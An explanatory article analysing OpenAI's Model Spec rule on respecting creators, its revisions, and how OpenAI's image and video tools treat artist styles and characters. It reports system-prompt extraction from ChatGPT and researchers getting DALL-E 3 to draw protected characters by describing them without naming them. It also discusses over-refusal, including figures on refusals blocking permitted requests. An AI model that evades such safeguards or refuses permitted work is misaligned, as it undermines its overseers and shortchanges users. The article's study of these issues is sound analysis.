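# OpenAI's Model Spec rule "Respect creators and their rights"

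## What does the rule say, and how has its wording changed?

"Respect creators and their rights" is a section of the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes how it wants its AI models to behave. The section consists of one sentence and two sample conversations, one in which a user asks for a song's lyrics and one in which a user asks to see a paywalled news article. OpenAI published the section in the first draft of the Model Spec on 8 May 2024. The sentence was word for word the same in the October 2025 version, but by then OpenAI had rewritten one of the sample answers, moved the section within the document and restated the document's goals.

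### The Model Spec and its chain of command

A language model learns its behaviour from a broad range of data, and its makers then steer that behaviour with further training. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which accompanied the first draft, gave two uses for the document. Outsiders could read and dispute the choices behind model behaviour, and OpenAI's researchers and trainers could work from it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training then favours the kind they prefer. The company later called the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*.

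The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. In tests that OpenAI published on its alignment blog, the later GPT-5 models had overall compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80 percent range. The company also cautioned that the public text may not include every detail of the behaviour it intends.

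A model often has several sets of instructions to follow at once. OpenAI sets general rules. A developer, meaning a customer who builds an application on OpenAI's models, adds standing instructions for that application, and then a user types a request. The chain of command is the ordering that decides whose instruction prevails when two conflict. In the October 2025 version it has five levels, from strongest to weakest:

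- Root: rules that come only from the Model Spec and the policies it contains, and that nobody can override in a conversation.
- System: rules that OpenAI can set or vary through its own messages to the model, for example to suit the user's age.
- Developer: the developer's instructions, together with defaults that a developer can explicitly change.
- User: the user's requests, together with defaults that a user or developer can explicitly change.
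- Guideline: weak defaults that give way to context. A request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

The creators rule is at root level, so a developer cannot turn it off. It would still apply if a developer set up a "library assistant" and told it to output whole books, an example OpenAI used in 2024.

OpenAI describes root rules as mostly prohibitions on conduct that could contribute to catastrophic risks, cause direct physical harm, violate laws or undermine the chain of command. Only the legal ground applies to reproducing song lyrics. Yet the general section on complying with applicable laws has system-level authority, one level below root, because OpenAI wants room to adapt to local law. So in the October 2025 version, OpenAI could use a system message to adjust a model's legal compliance by country, while the root-level rule on creators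 applied everywhere.

### The copyright law behind the rule

Intellectual property includes patents, trade marks and copyright, and copyright is the right that matters for lyrics and news articles. In the United States, where OpenAI is based, copyright arises automatically once an author puts an original work into a lasting form, such as writing or a recording. For a limited time, the owner has the exclusive right to copy the work, adapt it, distribute copies, and perform or display it in public. The owner can be someone other than the author, since songwriters often transfer their rights to a music publisher and a newspaper usually owns what its staff write.

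Reproduction means copying all or a substantial part of a work. A work keeps its protection even if people can easily find it online, as with lyrics that appear on a dozen websites.

A work is in the public domain when no copyright restricts it, usually because the term has run out. By 2026, works published before 1931 were in the public domain in the United States. An owner can also give up the rights. OpenAI did this with the Model Spec in February 2025, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), so anyone may copy or adapt the creators rule without asking.

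Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. No number of words is automatically safe. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed a few hundred words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, partly because they came from the heart of the book.

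Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, notes or lines an author chose. It does not protect facts or ideas, and generally does not protect a style as such. A newspaper owns its reporter's sentences about an epidemic, but anyone may report the same facts in other words. A painter can object to a copy of a painting, but generally not to someone else's new painting in the same style.

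### One sentence and two examples

The rule tells the assistant, OpenAI's word for the model in conversation, to try to help users but also to respect creators, the work they make and the intellectual property rights they hold.

In the lyrics example, a user asks for the words of an unnamed song by an unnamed artist. OpenAI specifies in the example's title that the song is not in the public domain. The approved answer in the October 2025 text declines to give the full lyrics and offers an analysis of the song's key themes. The rule-breaking answer printed next to it begins with the first verse.

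In the paywall example, a user pastes a link to a 2020 article about COVID and asks to see it. In the approved answer, the assistant says it can't bypass paywalls and asks whether the user is looking for particular information from when the pandemic was first declared. OpenAI doesn't include a sample wrong answer with this example.

Both approved answers follow copyright's distinction between expression and ideas. The user can get a discussion of what the lyrics mean instead of the lyrics themselves, and the facts the article reported instead of its text. This is a sensible way to be helpful within the law. It works quite well for a reader who wants to know what happened in early 2020, but it hardly helps someone who wants the words to sing along.

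Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the two examples "importantly distinct" in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, his commentary on the 2024 draft. He pointed out that song lyrics are typically free to find. By contrast, a publisher charges for access to a paywalled article. American law also treats the two requests differently. Printing lyrics raises a question of copying, whereas getting round a technical barrier can breach the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 even if no one then copies anything. OpenAI uses the word "respect" to cover both and does not define it.

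OpenAI also doesn't state how much text a model may reproduce. The approved answer withholds the "full" lyrics, which might allow a couplet or a chorus, but no example tests that. "Creators" is vague too, since the person who wrote a song and the company that owns it may want different things. The sentence lists creators and their work separately from their legal rights. A reader could take this to mean that the assistant owes creators something beyond what the law requires, such as credit, though neither example addresses this.

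OpenAI explains other rules in more detail. The privacy section, which comes directly after the creators rule, says that whether information is private depends partly on context, and contrasts an official's office phone number with a personal one. It also gives three scenarios, each with a needless refusal among the wrong answers. The creators section illustrates only the mistake of giving away too much, so a model trained on it gets no example of refusing too much, although the rule also calls for helpfulness.

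The rule's placement adds to this tilt. OpenAI put it under "Restricted content", which has no exception for informational or historical purposes. Its only exception is for reworking material the user supplied. Under American fair use law, by contrast, a teacher's or critic's purpose counts in favour of copying. Taken literally, the Model Spec is stricter than that law on this point, at least for whatever material the rule restricts.

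### From the 2024 draft to the 2026 revision

| Version | Status of the creators rule | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | One of six rules, with platform authority | First publication; the lyrics answer is a bare refusal |
| February 2025 | Platform-level section under "Stay in bounds" | OpenAI intends the section to cover every ground for refusal |
| September 2025 | Root-level section | "Root" replaces "platform" and outranks system messages; refusals move to safe completion |
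| October 2025 | Root-level section | Same sentence as in 2024; the lyrics answer offers an analysis, and a wrong answer stands beside it |
| December 2025 and August 2026 | No announced change | Guidance on teenagers and other topics, plus small edits |
| October 2026 | No announced change | OpenAI reorganises the document around five values and calls the model "GPT" |

The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), which had a simpler structure than later versions, sorted its principles into objectives, rules and defaults. Objectives gave a general direction, and defaults were behaviors that a developer or user could change. Rules were for high-stakes situations in which OpenAI considered the possible consequences unacceptable, so no developer or user could override them. The creators rule was one of six. The others covered the chain of command, obedience to the law, dangerous information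 such as instructions for chemical and biological weapons, personal privacy, and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content.

In that draft, the approved reply to the lyrics request was "Sorry, I can't help with that," with no offer of other help. The paywall reply already had its present wording, including the offer to look for information.

In February 2025 OpenAI replaced the three-part scheme with thematic sections, each with its own level of authority. It placed the creators rule in "Stay in bounds", which sets limits on what the assistant will do. Mowshowitz's commentary on that version, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rule among the platform rules. OpenAI wrote that "Stay in bounds" was meant to cover every reason its models should refuse a request, whereas the 2024 list of rules had not claimed to be exhaustive. A model that refused a request over copyright therefore now had to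 base the refusal on the creators rule or the section on applicable laws.

The September 2025 update raised the rule's authority. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the platform and system levels had previously carried the same authority. OpenAI renamed the platform level "root" and placed it above system, so its own system messages could no longer override the rule in a particular product. Nothing changed for developers and users, who already could not override it.

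The same update changed refusals to what OpenAI calls safe completion, in which the model withholds the disallowed part of a request, tells the user so, and offers help that the rules permit. OpenAI expected this to make responses near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent. The October 2025 lyrics answer follows this pattern, since it identifies what the model is withholding and offers an analysis instead.

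September 2025 is therefore the most likely date for the new lyrics answer, though OpenAI's notes do not mention the example and the company could have revised it earlier. The notes for the October 2025 release cover mental health, users' ties to other people, the authority of tool outputs and minor copy edits. OpenAI also softened other sample refusals over the same period. In 2024 the approved reply to a request for an erotic story was the same flat apology as for lyrics, and by October 2025 it was a story without the explicit detail. OpenAI kept the flat apology for a user who asks how to multiply a dangerous pathogen, and added a comment that a hard refusal is appropriate when intent is malicious. The new lyrics answer looks like part of this general softening, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI had changed its mind about copyright, though it does treat people who ask for lyrics as users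 who deserve an alternative.

OpenAI has not announced any later changes to the rule. In December 2025 it added principles for users under 18 and mentioned "minor edits and clarifications" elsewhere. In August 2026 it revised its guidance on teenagers and on false premises, added a section about the model's capabilities and limits, and again mentioned small, unlisted changes. OpenAI had said in February 2025 that it would stop writing a blog post for every update, so a change of a few words in this one-sentence rule could easily go unnoticed.

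The revision of 29 October 2026 was much larger. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models increasingly need to exercise judgement in situations their instructions don't address. It regrouped the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that the chain of command became part of the section on faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, adds that the document now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", adjusts defaults, and drops most detailed style guidance. The note does not mention creators or copyright.

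Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. He noticed that the new text explains the purpose of root rules differently, with less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information or violating applicable laws. That explanation fits the creators rule better than the old one did. He also found that OpenAI had demoted one principle, on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, from root to user level. OpenAI announced no change to the creators rule, which is some reason to think that its sentence and rank survived, with "GPT" as the new subject, but the October 2025 wording is safer to quote.

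### Whose interests the rule serves

The rule does not state a reason, so readers have to look for one in the goals that OpenAI sets out at the start of the document, which have changed. In 2024, one of the three objectives was "Benefit humanity", which OpenAI explained as considering benefits and harms to many stakeholders, "including content creators and the general public". Creators were the only group it named besides the general public. By October 2025, OpenAI had replaced these objectives with three goals that do not mention creators: deploy models that empower developers and users, prevent serious harm to users or others, and maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm.

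The wording of the goals partly supports the view that a rule meant to benefit artists and writers became one meant to protect OpenAI from legal risk. The rule could be traced directly to creators' interests in the 2024 draft, while legal risk to OpenAI is a much more immediate reason for it in the 2025 text.

But the company's own interests were already in the 2024 objectives, which included "Reflect well on OpenAI" by respecting social norms and applicable law. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, months before the first draft appeared. The later goals can still cover creators, as some of the "others" whom models should not seriously harm, although "serious" sets a high bar for a songwriter who loses a few visits to a licensed lyrics site. OpenAI also kept its mission of benefiting humanity in the overview. The change in the goals is therefore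 much better evidence of how OpenAI chose to explain its document than of why it wrote this rule.

The change probably has little practical effect on models, because the instruction itself stayed the same and OpenAI describes the overview as written mainly for human readers. But the overview also gives the model "useful context", which matters most where an instruction is vague. Suppose a user asks for the full text of a poem by a living writer who has no publisher and could never afford a lawsuit. If "respect" is about avoiding harm to creators, the model has as much reason to decline as it would with a famous song, but it has much less reason if the rule is meant to keep OpenAI out of court.

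## How is the model meant to decide a particular request?

Under the October 2025 text, a model asked for a song's lyrics should work out which instructions apply, drop any that conflict with a stronger one, withhold what the creators rule forbids and help with the rest. The answer is clear for a whole song or book, but much less clear for a couplet, a translation or a detailed summary.

### Sorting the instructions

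Under the Model Spec, the model first gathers every instruction that might apply to the request, from the Spec itself and from the unquoted plain text of messages by OpenAI, the developer and the user. Each instruction has the authority of its source. Quoted text, attached files and web pages have no authority by default, so the model would treat a note in an uploaded songbook that permits reprinting as information, not as an instruction. The model then discards any instruction that conflicts with the wording or implied intent of one with more authority, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that looks like a mistake.

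OpenAI's library example illustrates this filter. A developer tells the model that it is a library assistant and can output any book at full length on request. A user then asks for the full text of *The Tale of the Four Clever Bunnies*, apparently an invented title. The model should refuse because both the developer's instruction and the user's request conflict with the creators rule, which is at root level. On most subjects, agreement between the developer and the user would be enough for the model to comply. OpenAI's example of a wrong answer begins with the book's first chapter.

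The example was in the first draft, where OpenAI approved only a flat apology. OpenAI kept the example in October 2025 but gave it a new answer, which declines to provide the full text and offers a concise plot summary (with or without spoilers), a character list or an analysis of themes. The lyrics example shifted to safe completion in the same way. The new answer also shows that OpenAI considers a summary with spoilers compatible with the rule.

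A user is not supposed to be able to argue the model out of a refusal. OpenAI tells the model not to let commands, moral appeals or logical arguments in lower-authority messages influence how it interprets higher-authority rules, and generally to stay out of such debates. This would apply even to a professor who correctly explains that copying a page for a class is fair use. The instruction is a sensible defence against manipulation, since anyone can claim to be a professor, but it also makes it hard for the model to consider the user's purpose, which matters a good deal in copyright law.

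### A developer who holds a licence

Even if the library had bought the right to distribute every book in its catalogue, the developer could not switch the rule off, because it is at root level. A system message from OpenAI could not switch it off either, even if OpenAI had itself signed a licence with the publisher.

The developer in the example says only that the assistant "can output" any book, and doesn't mention a licence. A developer who had one might not need to override the rule. The rule requires respect for intellectual property rights, and a library that copies a book with the owner's permission doesn't infringe them, so printing the book would already comply.

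A model can't verify a licence in a conversation, and the operator of a pirate site could claim permission in the same words as a public library. If the model believed every such claim, the rule would restrain only developers unwilling to lie about having permission. OpenAI therefore probably intends the stricter reading, under which claiming to have a licence doesn't change the model's decision.

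The rule places only a modest burden on most licensed businesses. For example, a library can keep the books in its own database and display them in its application, while the model helps readers find the right one and answers their questions. The developer could also put the text of a book into the conversation, in which case OpenAI's provisions on supplied material would apply.

### Text that the user supplies

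The transformation exception lets the model rework material that it could not have produced on its own. The exception was very broad in the 2024 draft, where OpenAI wrote that, despite the earlier rules, the assistant should "never refuse" to transform or analyse content the user had supplied, as long as it added no significant new information. The creators rule was one of those earlier rules, so the exception covered a pasted song. The model was supposed to assume that the user had the rights and permissions to provide the text, because OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from violating other people's rights.

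OpenAI had narrowed the exception by February 2025. In that version, as Zvi Mowshowitz outlines it in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the exception covers "restricted" and "sensitive" content but not "prohibited" content, which consists only of sexual material involving minors. In the October 2025 text, OpenAI tells the model to comply with "limited requests", such as to translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify or reformat what the user has provided. The exception overrides only the policies on restricted or sensitive content. The model also may not fill in missing parts of disallowed material, so a user who pastes two verses of a protected song can't use the exception to get the third.

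It is no longer obvious that pasted copyrighted text is covered, because that depends on whether it counts as restricted content. OpenAI placed the creators rule under that heading and introduced its examples with "such as", which leaves room for others. It also kept the assumption that users have the rights to what they provide, and mentioned that it may respond to reports of "unauthorized content". But the only examples it names are information hazards and sensitive personal data. Mowshowitz's outline describes the category by the same two examples and lists the creators rule separately. The two sample conversations don't help, since one is about translating a question on buying cannabis and the other is about extracting names and phone numbers from an alumni directory.

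The classification matters because the exception and the creators rule are both root-level, and OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. If pasted lyrics are restricted content, the exception applies and the model should translate them. If they aren't, the exception can't override the creators rule, and a model that identified a conflict would have to decline.

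The evidence favours coverage, mainly because the model is told to assume permission. That instruction would have little point unless some of the material belonged to other people. Privacy could explain part of it, as with the alumni directory, but "rights" is a natural word for copyright. OpenAI also says that the model will often lack the context to judge whether a use is unauthorised, and leaves misuse to measures outside the Model Spec, such as monitoring and blocking. A separate section forbids the model to act as an enforcer of laws. Asking users where they got their lyrics would fit badly with these provisions.

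OpenAI justifies the exception on the grounds that it adds little harm, because the user already has the material and many other tools can translate or reformat it. That reasoning works quite well for a summary or a spelling correction but is weaker for a long translation. American copyright law gives the owner control over translations, and a complete French version of a pasted novel could compete with an edition the author had licensed. OpenAI may have meant the word "limited" to exclude such requests, but it does not define the word.

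Links and titles do not count as supplied content in either version. If a user sends a link to a lyrics page and asks for the song in Spanish, the model should refuse, even though the user could copy the lyrics from the page and paste them in. This makes sense for a paywalled article, because a user who sends only a link may not have access to the text. For a free lyrics page, it is mainly an inconvenience. The user also cannot get around the rule by asking the model to recall the lyrics and give them in Spanish, because OpenAI treats disallowed content in another language, in cipher or written backwards as if the model had provided it directly.

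### One song and one article

The table applies the October 2025 text to an invented 2019 song, "The Ferryman's Umbrella", by a living singer, and to an invented subscriber-only newspaper article about a harbour closure.

| Request | What the model should do | What OpenAI leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All the lyrics | Decline, and offer an analysis or similar help | Very little |
| Two lines of the song, for the user to comment on | No direct answer | Whether the model may quote at all, and at what length |
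| All the lyrics of a different song, from 1912 | Provide them | How sure the model must be that the copyright has expired, and in which country |
| A translation of lyrics the user has pasted | Translate them, if they count as restricted content | Whether they do, and what "limited" means |
| The lyrics from a page the user links to | Decline | Whether it matters that the page is free |
| A new song in the singer's manner | No direct answer, but no stated ground for refusing | How close the imitation may come |
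| A summary of the paywalled article | Summarise it if the user pastes it; otherwise offer information about the events | How detailed a summary may be |

The two-line quotation is the hardest of these cases. A model that took the document's structure literally might refuse it, because restricted content has no exception for informational purposes. The same model could quote a line of extremist propaganda to explain why it is harmful, because OpenAI files propaganda under sensitive content, where context counts.

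The case for giving the two lines is stronger. The approved lyrics answer withholds only the "full" lyrics, and OpenAI says the assistant should never refuse unless the chain of command requires it. A short quotation for comment would often be fair use, which doesn't violate the singer's legal rights. This case no longer holds if the user keeps asking for the next two lines. OpenAI sets no limit on the total quoted across a conversation, but it tells the model to follow the spirit of instructions and to assume that earlier messages are still relevant, so the model should be able to recognise when someone is collecting a whole song in pieces.

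OpenAI's lyrics example covers only songs that are not in the public domain, so in principle the model has no ground to refuse the lyrics of a song from 1912. But the model may not know a song's date, and a modern recording of an old ballad can include new verses with their own copyright. The library example doesn't give a date or copyright status for its book about bunnies, so a model could wrongly learn from it to refuse any whole book, even one in the public domain such as *Pride and Prejudice*.

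When asked for a new song in a singer's style, the model should write new lines rather than rearrange the singer's existing ones. Copyright generally does not protect a singer's style, and OpenAI gives no example of the model declining to imitate one in words, though image tools may treat a painter's style differently. OpenAI strongly discourages refusals without a clear basis, and the word "respect" is a weak reason to refuse, even if it might suggest some restraint towards a living artist.

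Whether the model should summarize the article depends on how the text reaches it. A subscriber who pastes the article is asking for one of the transformations OpenAI lists. If a user sends only a link, the model should say that it can't bypass the paywall, but it can still share what it knows about the harbour from other sources. OpenAI doesn't limit how detailed a summary can be, and a 400-word summary of a 600-word article could leave few people with a reason to subscribe. The closest guidance is the word "concise" in the library answer.

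### Mowshowitz's objections and OpenAI's reasons for brevity

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec* (2024), Mowshowitz questions what a refusal achieves. He describes searching for the theme from *Ghostbusters* and finding the full lyrics on the website Genius in five seconds, so a model that refuses to print them keeps almost nothing from the user.

This is a good reason to treat lyrics more leniently than paywalled articles if the rule exists to prevent harm to creators. It is a weaker reason if the rule exists to protect their legal rights, because those rights don't lapse when a website publishes the lyrics. OpenAI has treated free availability inconsistently. Its 2024 draft told the model to lean towards sharing information that was easy to find online when the risk was chemical or biological weapons, but to withhold private information about people "even if the information is available somewhere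 online". OpenAI put neither instruction in the creators rule. The lyrics example suggests the stricter approach, since the words of most well-known songs are easy to find.

None of the examples on creators tests the other problem, which is quantity. Mowshowitz wrote that many of the examples OpenAI added elsewhere in the document in October 2026 have "overdetermined answers" and so fail to teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The older examples on creators have the same weakness.

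In March 2026 OpenAI explained why it gives few examples. It chooses the ones it finds most informative and uses broader sets of tests to cover rarer situations. It also said that the Model Spec doesn't record "every internal policy distinction" and aims to make the most important decisions understandable. OpenAI may therefore have an internal limit on how many lines a model can quote. A practical reason not to publish one, though OpenAI doesn't give it, could be that users would know exactly how much to ask for at a time.

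This is a fair defence of a short document, but it doesn't explain the choice of examples. OpenAI wrote in the same account that examples often sit near "an important decision boundary" and that good ones expose difficult conflicts. A request for a complete song is far from that boundary, and one for its chorus would be much closer. OpenAI also wants a reader to be able to answer a realistic request in a way that another reader would recognise as clearly within or outside the rules, but two careful readers could easily disagree about an answer that quotes the chorus.

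Besides adding more examples, OpenAI could list considerations for the model to weigh, as it does for some other decisions, such as how an agent should limit the side effects of its actions. For creators, these might include the share of the work requested, whether the user already has it, and whether the answer would replace something the creator sells. OpenAI says it publishes the Model Spec partly to help people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", but a user who asks for a chorus and gets a refusal currently can't tell whether OpenAI intended it.

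## How do OpenAI's image and video tools handle artists' styles and characters?

The creators rule doesn't mention style. OpenAI's limits on imitating artists come from its policies and safeguards for each image or video product. The first came in autumn 2023, about seven months before the first draft of the Model Spec, when OpenAI said its new image generator DALL-E 3 would decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. Copyright can protect a character such as Nintendo's Mario but not a style, but OpenAI's image tools have treated the two in much the same way, mainly by screening for names.

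### DALL-E 3 and the removal of names

DALL-E 3 made pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. In ChatGPT, users told the language model GPT-4 what they wanted, and GPT-4 wrote a more detailed prompt for DALL-E 3.

This gave OpenAI several places to intervene, which it described in the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the tool's risks and safeguards. ChatGPT could refuse the request. Classifiers, programs that sort text or images into categories, could flag the user's message or block the finished picture. OpenAI also kept lists of blocked words and used the rewriting step to remove public figures' names and describe branded objects in generic terms.

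OpenAI added a refusal covering living artists and a blocklist of their names, citing "important questions and concerns within the creative community". It discussed these measures in a separate section from copyright and trade marks. That section shows two images of cats, one from a prompt for a "Picasso-inspired" cat and the other from the same prompt without the name. The refusal would not have applied to Picasso, who died in 1973.

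OpenAI's public descriptions of the safeguard varied in strength. *About DALL·E 3* says OpenAI designed the tool to decline requests for images in the style of a living artist. *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT* says the same, but also makes the weaker statement that OpenAI had taken steps to "limit the model's likelihood" of producing such images.

The weaker statement fits better with OpenAI's instructions to ChatGPT, which users extracted by getting the model to repeat them. In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) published excerpts. He also reproduced the extraction himself and considered it very unlikely that the model had made the text up. The instructions ruled out the style of any artist whose last work was less than 100 years old, with Picasso and Frida Kahlo as examples. ChatGPT was to replace the artist's name with three adjectives, a related movement or era, and the artist's main medium. A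 request for a cat by Kahlo might become one for a vivid, symbolic and intimate oil painting of a cat in the tradition of Mexican modernism. ChatGPT was also told to replace the names of studios. If the user asked, it could say that it couldn't reference the artist, but it was not to mention the policy.

A later version reportedly moved the cut-off to 1912. *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (2024) prints a set of DALL-E instructions that includes that year. The paper used them as a template for its own experiment, so the wording may not be exactly OpenAI's. The table applies each version to the same names.

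| Name in the request | Allowed under the public promise on living artists? | Allowed under the 100-year instruction? | Allowed under the reported 1912 instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent van Gogh (died 1890) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gustav Klimt (died 1918) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pablo Picasso (died 1973) | Yes | No | No |
| A painter working today | No | No | No |
| Studio Ghibli | Yes | No | No |

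The public promise and the instructions seem to have different purposes. A rule about living artists protects people who still earn money from their work. A cut-off a century ago looks more like a copyright term and would make sense as a precaution against lawsuits, even though copyright doesn't cover style.

Replacing an artist's name doesn't necessarily remove the style. Spyscape's *The Art Of Conversation* describes a test in which the user asked ChatGPT for a cat in the style of Yayoi Kusama, the Japanese artist famous for polka dots and mirrored rooms. ChatGPT wrote a prompt that left out Kusama's name but described an oil painting of a cat in a room of infinite mirrored reflections, dotted with colourful polka dots.

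### Characters without their names

The same problem is more serious for characters, because copyright can protect their appearance. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that DALL-E 3 could produce protected characters and designs. It said it transformed or refused some requests but could not anticipate every variation.

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang et al., 2024) examines how easily image models produce characters that the user hasn't named. DALL-E 3 blocked requests that named Mario or Batman, but it drew both when the researchers described them instead. The most detailed tests used Playground v2.5, an openly available image model, and 50 characters from films, animation and video games. About 60 percent of the characters appeared when the prompt contained the name, and about 48 percent when it contained only a 60-word description. These figures are approximate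 because the AI model that judged whether each character was present was 82.5 percent accurate. They suggest that removing a character's name from the prompt only slightly reduces how often the character appears.

The researchers also used instructions extracted from DALL-E to simulate OpenAI's rewriting step. GPT-4 rewrote "Mario" as a prompt for a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls, and an artist who followed that description would still draw Mario. The researchers recommended combining rewriting with negative prompts, which list what the image model should leave out, such as a red hat.

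Sometimes the rewriting left a famous name in place. When Willison asked ChatGPT to turn a pelican and a walrus into muppets, it wrote prompts for "Muppet versions" of the two animals.

### GPT-4o and the Studio Ghibli pictures

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI introduced image generation within GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The tool could also redraw users' photographs. OpenAI promoted the tool's range of styles, which it attributed in *Introducing 4o image generation* to training on images in "a vast variety of image styles".

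OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) keeps the refusal for living artists' styles in almost the same words as in 2023. OpenAI said it was taking a "conservative approach" while it learned how the creative community used the tool. In the addendum, OpenAI cited the Model Spec, then ten months old, in support of creative freedom, but not in the section on artists' styles.

OpenAI was trying to refuse fewer requests at the time. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, the company's head of model behaviour described a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to preventing real-world harm, and wrote that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. The essay covers public figures, offensive content, hate symbols and minors, but not artists.

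OpenAI might want fewer refusals because, in its own tests, they also blocked permitted requests. On prompts from outside testers who were trying to get around the safeguards, letting the chat model refuse requests raised the share of outcomes without a policy violation from 95.5 to 97.1 percent. But the system's score for not refusing permitted requests fell from 94.1 to 85.6 percent. These figures cover all of OpenAI's image policies together, so the style refusal alone could block far fewer permitted requests.

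Within days, users were turning photographs and internet memes into images in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that made *Spirited Away*. O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images*, interviewed a German entrepreneur who had uploaded a photo of his cat and was thinking of hanging the result on his wall. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, switched to a Ghibli-style profile picture. The company said that it refused the styles of individual living artists but permitted "broader studio styles", which people had used for "truly delightful and inspired original fan creations". This policy was looser than the 2023 instructions, which had told ChatGPT to replace studios' names as well.

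Ghibli is a hard case for this distinction. Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded the studio and directed many of its best-known films, was still alive at 84, and O'Brien and Parvini describe the style users were copying as his. OpenAI's policy should block a request for a portrait in Miyazaki's style but allow the same portrait in Ghibli's style, even though the two pictures could look nearly identical.

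ChatGPT did not apply even this rule consistently. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* reported that some Ghibli requests worked in tests, while others produced a copyright warning. The outlet suggested that the warnings might come from the language model's own behaviour rather than a deliberate restriction. That is plausible, because a model trained to be careful about copyright could easily extend that caution to styles.

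Karla Ortiz, an artist who was suing other makers of image generators, called the trend exploitation. She objected that OpenAI was using Ghibli's "branding, their name, their work, their reputation" to promote its products, and said such companies did not care about artists' livelihoods. Many people shared a 2016 clip in which Miyazaki called an AI animation "an insult to life itself". He was reacting to a writhing, zombie-like figure that reminded him of a disabled friend, so the clip is weak evidence of his view of Ghibli-style portraits. But he also said he would never want to use the technology in his work. The studio had not commented when O'Brien and Parvini published their article.

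### Sora 2 and the question of who must object

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the tool could include copyrighted characters unless their owners opted out. OpenAI told studios and talent agencies about the policy but would not accept a single request covering everything a studio owned. *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025) explains that owners had to flag particular videos or ask OpenAI to block particular characters. One user had already put Ronald McDonald into an episode of the dating show *Love Is Blind*.

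The opt-out reversed the default that OpenAI had set for text. A model that follows the Model Spec declines to print a whole protected book even if the publisher hasn't objected. With Sora 2, OpenAI initially allowed the use of characters unless their owners opted out, even though copyright can protect characters as well as text. The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2* (2025) quoted Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, as saying OpenAI was "certainly opening themselves up to lawsuits in particular cases".

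OpenAI changed course within three days. In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised rights holders more detailed control over characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness but with additional controls". He said many were excited about "interactive fan fiction" but wanted to specify how people could use their characters, including not at all. OpenAI also planned to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to be used, according to Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners' control for Sora AI video app* (2025). The promise moved OpenAI towards asking first, but letting owners block a character does not guarantee that the tool will leave it out until they agree.

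In the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), Charles Rivkin, who heads the trade body for the large American studios, said videos infringing its members' films and characters had proliferated. He said OpenAI, not the rights holders, was responsible for preventing this. OpenAI had previously put much of the responsibility on users. Its older terms for DALL-E, reprinted in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), forbade customers from infringing other people's rights and required them to indemnify OpenAI for their use of the tool.

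Rivkin has the better argument about famous characters. OpenAI can recognise Batman at least as easily as Warner Bros. can search everyone's videos, and it can act before a video exists. His argument is weaker for an obscure character from a self-published comic, because OpenAI may have no way to identify the character without hearing from the owner.

In Japan, the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), an anti-piracy body for publishers, studios and game companies, sent OpenAI a written request on 27 October 2025. It was acting for 36 companies, according to GamesRadar's *Studio Ghibli, Square Enix, Bandai Namco and more Japanese companies demand OpenAI*. CODA asked OpenAI not to train on its members' content without permission and to respond sincerely to their complaints about Sora 2's output. It argued that Japanese copyright law requires permission beforehand and that a later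 opt-out is not enough, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Japan's CODA urges OpenAI to stop using member content*. Studio Ghibli is a CODA member, though the request concerned Sora 2 and not the pictures from March.

### The tools in 2026

Sora did not last long enough to show how well owner control would work. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company added longer videos and characters reusable across videos to the developer version of Sora on 12 March 2026. By 28 March it had published a schedule for closing Sora. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, which tracks OpenAI's notices, lists end dates of 26 April for the website and app and 24 September for the developer version, both now past.

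OpenAI also removed DALL-E 3 from its developer platform on 12 May 2026, along with DALL-E 2, and directed developers to its newer GPT Image models. The extracted instructions about 100 years and 1912 therefore describe an older system and are not good evidence of what ChatGPT does with Picasso's name today.

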